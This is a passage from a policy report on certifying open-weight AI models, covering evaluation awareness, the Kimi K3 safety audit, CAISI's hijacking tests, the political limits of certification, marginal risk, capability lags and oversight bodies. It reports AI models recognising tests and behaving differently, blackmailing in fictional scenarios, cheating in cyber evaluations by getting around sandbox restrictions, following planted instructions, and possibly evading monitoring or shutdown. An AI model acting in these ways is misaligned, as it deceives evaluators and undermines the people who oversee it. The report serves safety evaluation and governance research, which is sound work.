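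### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested and reduced emissions. An AI model can do something similar without anyone programming it to. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. This ability can make a test result unreliable if the model also behaves differently when it detects a test.

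*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three closed families scored highest in its family, while the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

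Those models were answering a direct question. In its sabotage study, UK AISI also counted how often a model raised the possibility of a test unprompted. When reasoning in writing before answering, the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 per cent. Rates for Chinese open models have risen fast. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research scored Kimi K2.6 at 60 per cent for awareness in a test of misaligned behaviour, GLM 5.1 at 39 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 17 per cent. Rates are much lower on more ordinary tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found them below 5 per cent throughout for 11 of 15 models, though Kimi K2.6 and Inkling exceeded that.

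Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Bharadwaj summarises work by UK AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports a broader experiment on eight open-weight models. The researchers inserted a sentence about being tested into the models' written reasoning, or cut such sentences out, and let the models continue. Answers to questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics hardly changed. The clearest exception was that putting the sentence at the start of the reasoning made noncommittal answers to political questions 11 percentage points more common. The researchers suspect that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

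The two findings may be compatible, because editing the written reasoning changes what a model has written about a test but perhaps not whether it has recognised one. When the researchers deleted sentences about the test, the models often wrote similar ones. Models can also recognise a test without writing about it, as *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports of Anthropic's Mythos. A certifier therefore shouldn't treat the absence of such sentences as proof that the model believed the scenario was real.

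A certifier could also make the opposite mistake and judge a safe model misaligned, because a model may misbehave in a test to give the researchers what they seem to want. A model that blackmails its fictional employer, for example, might be dangerous or might only be playing the role it thinks the test calls for. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) explores this explanation in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. It reports that strengthening the model's internal features linked to flattery raised its awareness of tests about as much as strengthening those linked to scheming.

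More realistic scenarios make it harder for models to tell a test from real use. UK AISI copied the tools and request patterns of a real coding assistant and gave models ordinary coding jobs in this setting. Most models could not tell records of these tests from records of real work, and the best was right only 62 per cent of the time. Scenarios that tested for sabotage were easier to spot because the tasks themselves looked suspicious. The researchers think some of this is unavoidable, since a model will rarely meet such high-stakes work in real use.

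Sometimes an evaluator cannot honestly give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A public certifier would also need to be free to decline. If the law allows release when the reviewer misses a deadline, an inconclusive test could have the same effect as a pass.

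Capability tests can also reveal how a model behaves. In July 2026 UK AISI disclosed that models had cheated in its cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for solutions, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment. These evaluations were not designed to tempt models into misbehaving, so the cheating is more convincing evidence of how they tend to behave than their responses to a fictional blackmail scenario. A certifier should therefore read the logs of its capability tests.

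### What access to the weights adds

Someone who holds the weights can look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A simple statistical test of these numbers, called a probe, can detect that the model has recognized a test even when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models examined, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used.

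Testers can also change a model's activations while it runs, which researchers call steering. They can suppress the signals linked to recognising a test and see whether the model still behaves well. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude 4.5, which gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. The model misbehaved more when its awareness of being tested was suppressed, in one trial 8 per cent of the time. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out that Anthropic had picked signals that grew stronger during alignment training, many of which concerned fake or suspicious content. Some of the apparent improvement in behaviour may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

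Steering can push a model into internal states that might never occur in normal use, so the 8 per cent is not a forecast of how often Claude would misbehave for customers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* similarly argues that an attacker's ability to control a model by steering doesn't show that some prompt would have the same effect. A certifier can use a bad result under steering as a reason to investigate, but would need other evidence before refusing a certificate.

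A certifier has to ask the developer of a closed model for this access, whereas anyone can test an open model. Two weeks after Kimi K3 became downloadable on 27 July 2026, an independent researcher published tests of its behaviour and the logs in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026). Agarwal tested the model through Moonshot's service, with written reasoning and Moonshot's filter on, and then ran the official weights on another company's computers, with both off.

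| Test of Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service | Official weights on another host |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade in the "undermining control" category | 7% | 95% |

A certifier that tested only Moonshot's service would have approved something quite different from the file that people download. The comparison can't show why the results differ, because the host, the filter and the reasoning all changed at once. It is also one person's work, with 100 runs of each blackmail scenario. But other researchers can rerun it changing one factor at a time, which nobody outside the company could do with a closed model.

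Agarwal's comparison models also show how awareness of being tested can distort a ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro blackmailed in 98 per cent of runs and mentioned a test in only 1 per cent. Kimi K3 mentioned a test far more often and blackmailed much less. Kimi may have better values, or it may just be better at recognising a well-known test. Of the 100 Kimi records that Agarwal read by hand, 42 contained "agentic misalignment", the name of the research behind the scenario, and 53 mentioned Anthropic, which created it.

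Publishing a test lets many outsiders repeat it, but its scenarios then end up in the training data of later models, which learn to recognise them. A certifier could publish its methods and old scenarios but keep new scenarios secret until it has used them. Outsiders can influence a model's release only if they get early access, as Apollo Research did with Inkling.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its result. A certificate might then state that a model sabotaged none of 500 tasks and mentioned in 90 of them that it might be in a test. A buyer could use such a statement, though it is less reassuring than the word "aligned".

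### What the US centre tested in DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese open models are the closest thing to government test reports on how an open model behaves. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised the first, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. That evaluation tested ability, cost and security and checked for Chinese Communist Party narratives, but later evaluations covered less.

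| Models and date of publication | Ability | Security or safeguards | CCP narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Much easier to hijack and to talk out of refusals | Four times as many as American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, behind leading American ones | No result reported | About 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
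| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier | No result reported | No result reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | Hacking only: well behind the best models | Safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks | No result reported |

DeepSeek's models did badly on CAISI's security tests. CAISI built software agents on the models and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents handled. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running frontier American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent.

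According to the Manhattan Institute memo, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights alone don't explain the hijacking result. A developer can therefore address the problem without closing its model, which makes resistance to hijacking a reasonable requirement for a certificate.

Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the narrative test as 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading CCP talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for American models. Describing the difference as "four times as many" is accurate for some of these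 comparisons, but it sounds worse than giving the percentages.

CAISI was following the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for testing Chinese models' alignment with state narratives, as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* notes. The published findings include no matching test of whether American models repeat the US government's misleading positions. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Buyers can learn something useful from the narrative results, but those results would be a poor template for a certificate.

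### Whose values may a state certify?

The hijacking test requires agreement only that a model should obey its user rather than an attacker, while the narrative test requires an official view of which statements about Chinese history and politics are misleading. CAISI's view may well be right in most cases, but a government that could refuse to certify a model because of its political statements would have power over political speech, and other governments could claim the same power.

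*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, August 2026) argues that the methods developers use to align a model work equally well for any purpose. For example, developers can filter training data to remove instructions for making a weapon or the history of a massacre, and they can train a model to refuse requests in order to protect the public or the ruling party.

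China already combines these purposes. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that its internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the required refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk, though it doesn't name the model in most of its published results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A foreign buyer shown a Chinese safety certificate would need to know which kind of test the model had passed.

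The concern extends beyond China and beyond governments. Ball and Hackemann also point to the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models, and to Elon Musk's changes to Grok after it gave answers he disliked.

Open weights complicate this argument. People who dislike a downloaded model's politics can try to train those politics out, as they do with refusals. A certifier that rewarded tamper-resistant safeguards would encourage methods that also make censorship harder to undo. Ball and Hackemann describe, but don't share, a libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance" for people under repressive governments. On that view, a perfectly durable safeguard would be a loss.

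A certificate can avoid much of this by covering only hazards that people with very different politics agree on, such as mass-casualty weapons, serious cyberattacks and hijacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that a test can be this narrow. It measured how far the model got in attacking software and a simulated company network, and whether the model's safeguards interfered. These measurements did not require either government to take a position on a political question such as Taiwan.

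The limit would need protection, because officials can interpret a word like "security" broadly. Chinese rules, for example, treat threats to "national unity" as a hazard. A law could list the hazards, forbid the certifier from adding any, and let developers challenge a refusal in court. Ball and Hackemann's critics reply that constitutions and courts already prevent most abuse in democracies, and that a government bent on censorship can simply ban a model. Both points are fair, but the public can see a ban and might never learn that a government had quietly demanded a model be retrained before certification.

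Narrative tests would still be worth running to inform buyers. Ball and Hackemann want standard benchmarks that cover many countries and show users what a model suppresses. A university or consumer group could run them on American, Chinese and European models and publish the results without a pass mark. Anyone can do this with open weights, so there is little need for a government to do it.

Limiting a certificate to agreed hazards would leave out much of what people mean by "aligned". For example, GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 was harmful, but people differ about where kindness becomes flattery. Deception is a borderline case, because almost everyone objects to a model that lies about having finished a job, but people differ on whether it should tell a polite lie about somebody's poem. A certifier could reasonably test whether a model lies about its work and leave polite lies to the market.

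### Is loss of control an agreed hazard?

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks from open models because there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They still regard loss of control as unacceptable, since it is among the red lines they adopt from an earlier framework.

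Their reason would justify holding open models to no stricter a standard than closed ones on this point. The most capable models are closed, so they will probably show dangerous tendencies first. Outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly, and each copy's owner can switch it off.

The tests are still worth running. A certifier has to judge the particular model it is given, and if that model tends to sabotage its overseers, that is a reason not to publish it, even if a closed model does the same. The evidence is also thin partly because few people have looked for it. As Agarwal notes, the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered its capabilities but not its intentions.

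Open release could also make a failure more damaging, even if it doesn't make one more likely. If a published model turned out to evade monitoring, nobody could recall it, and Tse and colleagues themselves count an ability to game monitoring among the flaws that could spread to products built on the model.

If a certifier confirms that a model sabotages work or resists shutdown, and rules out play-acting, it should hold back the weights until the developer has fixed the problem. If it finds no such behaviour, it should not call the model controllable, because current tests are too weak to show that. It should instead list the scenarios it tried and how often the model recognised them as tests.

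## How much risk does one more open model add?

The decision to certify an open model depends on its marginal risk, the risk its release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Even if worst-case tests show that the model can help with a serious attack, publishing its weights may not make anyone less safe, because attackers may already have something as good.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst names a particular threat, then works out how much of that harm happens without open models and what already defends against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Phishing shows why existing defences matter. A model may write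 a more convincing fake email, but a browser warning that blocks the link works regardless of how well the email is written. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to studies of cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added.

### Choosing the baseline

The added risk depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench to test how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent.

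| Baseline | What Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|
| Web search | A great deal, since a search engine can find a published attack but cannot write a new one |
| GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time | 8 points, up from 24 per cent |
| Leading American closed models with their outside safeguards off | Nothing, since they scored far higher |
| The same closed models as the public gets them | Not measured; perhaps most of the 32 per cent |

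*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American models an average of 76.2 per cent, which makes Kimi K3 seem fairly harmless by comparison. The testers measured the American models' full ability by switching off their external safeguards, whereas a criminal with an ordinary account gets the version with safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Claude's developer, report that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models, though a skilled group might find a better technique. If the safeguards hold most of the time, a downloadable model that scores 32 per cent is more useful to most criminals than a closed one that scores 76 per cent and refuses. A certifier should therefore judge a closed model only by what outsiders can get from it with its safeguards on.

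The best existing open model is the most useful baseline for a release decision, and Thinking Machines used this baseline for Inkling. But a new model can score only slightly higher on average and still have a new ability. Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, yet in one of ten attempts it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network, which only closed models had done in earlier tests.

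An open model that adds no new abilities can still add risk by making existing ones cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Governments need to know how soon an open model will match today's best closed ones. UK AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited a technically trained novice, and the hardest suited an expert with over ten years' experience. The institute then looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well as the open ones. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier.

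The institute also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Kimi K3 later completed. The network has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to work through. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The overall estimate of the gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI trusts the seven-month figure less, because it rests on few simulated networks and a model may get stuck on a long task for reasons unrelated to hacking. The researchers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

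*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured general capability with an index designed to keep scores comparable over time. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

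These lags don't show a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would put open models further behind the best existing systems.

Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at four months between January and May 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months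 earlier.

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Z.AI described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used an unpublished programming test and found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Developers can train on published tests, sometimes by accident. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so a fair comparison of open and closed models needs test material that is new to both.

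Changes to an index can also change how far a model appears to trail the leader. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it appeared in October, three points behind the leader. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* later gave its score as 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. By then, both the leader and the tests that make up the index had changed. A law that tied a release rule to such an index would give the company running it a say in which models developers could publish.

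The same article reports that the gap might widen to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented American chips and closed developers are making their models harder to imitate. A certifier should measure the gap regularly rather than write a number into its rules.

### How long defenders have

UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 matched it on at least one test before the end of August. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Barry's broader measure shows open models lagging by over six months, but defenders would be wise to plan for about four.

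A lead of a few months also now means a larger gap in hacking ability than earlier estimates implied. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports UK AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model with a four-month lead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open model can, and one with a seven-month lead about 2.8 times as long. Under the institute's previous estimate of eight months per doubling, those figures would have been 1.4 and 1.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded even the faster projection.

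Only some defenders can use the time. A bank with early access to a closed model can search its own software for flaws, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that an open system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both can be right about different organisations, because Delangue's point holds best where somebody else maintains the defence and updates it automatically.

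GLM-5.3 can attack some flaws before users have received the repair, as Epoch AI found with Firefox, so there may be almost no warning for an individual flaw. Getting repairs to users faster would help with this, but delaying the next open model would not help much, since GLM-5.3 is already public.

The headline figures understate how long poorly funded attackers have to wait. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised processors, so these attackers must either rent access from a host, which can watch for abuse, or wait for a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from up to a year earlier. A certifier could therefore give defenders two dates for each new dangerous capability: when well-funded groups will probably have it, and when anybody will.

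### Small steps across a fixed line

Comparing each new model only with the best existing open model can permit a large rise in danger over several releases. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certifier scores models from 0 to 100 on how much they would help a novice make a biological weapon, and experts judge that the help becomes serious at 50. The best open model scores 30, and a new one may exceed the current best by up to 5 points. Four successive releases could then raise the best score to 50, even though each one met the rule.

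Over the next year, five developers submit models that score 34, 39, 43, 48 and 52. None adds more than 5 points, so all five pass. Together they raise the score by 22 points and cross the line, although each model makes little difference on its own.

An absolute rule that no model may score 50 or more would have stopped the fifth model. But it would allow a single jump from 30 to 48, which might surprise defenders who had prepared for a slow rise. And if someone abroad had already published a model that scored 52, the rule would block an identical domestic one for almost no benefit.

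A combined rule avoids these problems. A model scoring below 50 may raise the best open score by up to 5 points, but a model scoring 50 or above may not raise it at all.

| Best open model | New model | Relative rule | Absolute rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 52 | Publish | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30 | 48 | Refuse | Publish | Refuse |
| 52 | 52 | Publish | Refuse | Publish |

Even under the combined rule, one careless release at 70 would raise the permitted level to 70 for everyone. That is tolerable if the careless release has already done the damage. But if testers overestimate the old model at 70 and score a new one at only 60 because they fail to draw out its full ability, they will approve a model that may be more dangerous than any already public.

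The permitted rise also has to be larger than the error in the tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of 8 July and 24 per cent in the joint British and American assessment two weeks later. A difference of nearly three points would often decide the outcome under a five-point rule. Using several tests and limiting the total rise since a fixed date would both help.

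Real steps have been larger than those in the example. The best published ExploitBench scores for open models rose from 24 per cent in June to 32 in July, 54 in August and 75 in November. The last two come from other tests, so the comparison is rough, but by November an open model was close to the average that the leading American models reached in July with their safeguards off.

Moonshot aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability. kv.by reports that on Moonshot's own hacking test, the open version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 per cent of the problems. The rule did make Moonshot hold something back, but it sets no fixed limit, because the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

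Tse and colleagues supply the missing part in principle, though somebody still has to choose the numbers. They treat certain outcomes as unacceptable whatever other developers do. They also ask developers to weigh openness against marginal risk at each stage, so their framework is closer to a combined rule than to either simple rule.

### When an equal model is already public

No national certifier receives every model. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Likewise, one country can allow a release that another would block. An American certifier could refuse an American model and find a Chinese equivalent on Hugging Face the next day.

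According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, believe that nobody can any longer confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Lawfare agrees. If so, refusing to certify another model of the same strength would achieve little. But the argument doesn't extend to stronger models or to other dangers. UK AISI says that its hacking results support no conclusions about other capabilities. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. A certifier can't assume that a dangerous biological ability is already public because a hacking ability is.

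The value of refusing to certify a model depends largely on how long the refusal keeps the model's capabilities from attackers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publishing a model would cause $10 million of extra damage a month until defenders adapted, and that an equally capable foreign model will be published in four months. Refusing the domestic model would prevent up to $40 million of damage. If the foreign model were already public, refusal would prevent almost no damage, and domestic users would have one fewer alternative to a model whose developer answers to another government.

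Whether a new model is equal to an existing one depends on the hardware it needs as well as its score. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below. A new model that matched the leader while running on a single processor would not raise the highest score, but it would make that ability available to many more people. The certifier should therefore compare a new model with models that run on similar hardware.

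Testing a foreign model after its release needs nobody's permission, though it can't prevent the release. CAISI downloaded Z.AI's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.AI's published results. It then told buyers that the model was harder to hijack than other Chinese open models and that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from developing attacks. The results also update the baseline for the next domestic model.

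The centre did not remove the safeguards trained into the weights, although it acknowledged that people can, so its figures for misuse are only lower bounds.

Testing closed models gives defenders more notice. If an American closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January, a certifier can warn hospitals and software makers to expect it in an open model by about May, wherever that model comes from. It can be hard to tell when a closed model acquired an ability, because companies improve models without renaming them. UK AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

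### Could countries share tests?

If several countries accepted one another's tests, developers would gain less by moving to the most lenient country and would find it harder to evade a refusal to certify. Countries would also duplicate less work. UK AISI and CAISI separately tested GLM-5.2 in mid-2026, and both compared its hacking ability with that of Opus 4.6. The second test was useful, but a tenth would add little, and most countries have no laboratory that could run one.

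The two bodies then tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. So outside governments can sometimes assess a foreign model before it becomes downloadable. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two bodies to a selection of tests, and neither government could have delayed the release.

International agreement beyond close allies such as Britain and the United States has been difficult, even on general principles. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration that supported open-source AI for the public, but neither Britain nor the United States signed it.

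Cooperation between the United States and China would be harder still. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has also tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of rented chips. Z.AI, which has reportedly postponed releases because of a chip shortage, would have to trust that department with an unreleased model and hope that a failing grade reflected safety and not trade policy. American officials would worry about showing a rival their test questions, which could reveal unpatched software flaws or which steps in making a weapon they consider hardest.

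Researchers have found some common ground. In 2026, Concordia AI and the American organisation FAR.AI held a workshop in Shanghai on governing open models. Stephen Casper, a prominent Western researcher on open-weight safety, commented on the framework that Concordia wrote with Z.AI. Tse and colleagues also cite a United Nations scientific panel, which argued that countries urgently need shared risk thresholds.

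Governments could begin by accepting each other's test scores while each decides for itself what score is acceptable. A Chinese laboratory might report that a model scored 46 on an agreed scale, and the United States could apply its own limit to that score. Each side could keep its questions secret if both first showed that their tests ranked a set of older open models in the same order. Once the new model's weights were public, either side could check the other's score, so a false one could be exposed within weeks.

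This has the best chance in biology, because an engineered epidemic would cross borders and neither government gains if a terrorist can start one. National interests diverge much more in hacking, since both governments employ hackers, and a model that breaks into foreign networks is a danger to one agency but a useful tool to another.

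## Do the oversight bodies have the means, independence and legal power?

Governments can rely on one another's test scores only if each has a competent body to produce them. Certifying open models would also require access before release, protection from political pressure, and legal power over the weights while they are still private, and no existing body has all of these.

| Body | Access before release | Power over publication of weights | What it makes public |
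|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | By voluntary agreement | None | Testing guidance and some assessments, recently of Chinese open models |
| UK AISI (Britain) | By voluntary agreement | None | Research and selected test results |
| AI Office (European Union) | Early notice of the largest models, and a legal power to demand access | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but developers needn't wait for approval | By law, a list of models with systemic risk |
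| Cyberspace Administration of China | A filing before a public service opens | Can keep a service closed, but the rules don't seem to cover a bare upload of weights | Lists of registered services |

### CAISSI's budget and access

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). In July, Transformer reported that UK AISI's budget was almost six times CAISSI's, apparently because it counted half of a $10 million federal loan, which CAISSI is receiving over two years, as part of CAISSI's budget. Either ratio gives UK AISI a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, and it also has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI.

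The shortage would matter more if CAISSI had to certify open models, because worst-case evaluation is expensive. If the fine-tuning it requires cost $1 million in computing per model, ten models would use up a year's allocation, leaving nothing for staff. A House bill would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million, the maximum House appropriators allow. The government could also charge developers. Industry fees fund nearly half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget, but a developer that gives its model away has less income to pay such fees.

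CAISI has better access to models than one would expect from its budget. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older ones. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

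A certifier of open weights would need this kind of access, but CAISI has it only while the companies choose to give it. The May announcement also left out Meta and Nvidia, both of which publish weights. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* adds that the centre lacks permanent legal standing, so an administration could sideline it without asking Congress.

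### Who does CAISSI answer to?

In April the White House removed CAISSI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, is now also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

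Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, but critics worry that the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Even the suspicion of interference would damage a certifier's credibility, because a developer that failed could blame politics, and buyers could suspect that one that passed had benefited from political connections.

CAISSI has had little influence on the government's decisions about models. Transformer reports that the agency seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable only days before the government took the model offline, and that the test results had little effect on the decision. Cabinet members, White House advisers and business leaders argued over it instead.

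CAISSI's mandate also combines evaluating AI models with promoting American technology. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. A centre that certified American open models while promoting them abroad would have a similar conflict.

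Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, perhaps to the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. That would reduce the commercial conflict of interest, but a department used to handling weapons secrets might publish even less.

### Has CAISSI stopped publishing?

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. The instruction to stop seems to date from June. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive order. The centre continued testing internally.

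The halt was partial. CAISI released assessments of three Chinese open models: GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Kimi K3 later that month and GLM-5.3 in September. In October the centre and two security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for AI.

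On 24 November, after the Associated Press story, CAISSI also asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people.

The centre therefore still explains how it tests and what it finds in Chinese models, but says little about what it finds in American ones. That would be a serious weakness in a certifier, because a hospital choosing between an American open model and a Chinese one needs comparable results for both. An agency that mostly publishes the failings of foreign competitors will also struggle to persuade people abroad that its certificates are about safety.

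### British influence without a veto

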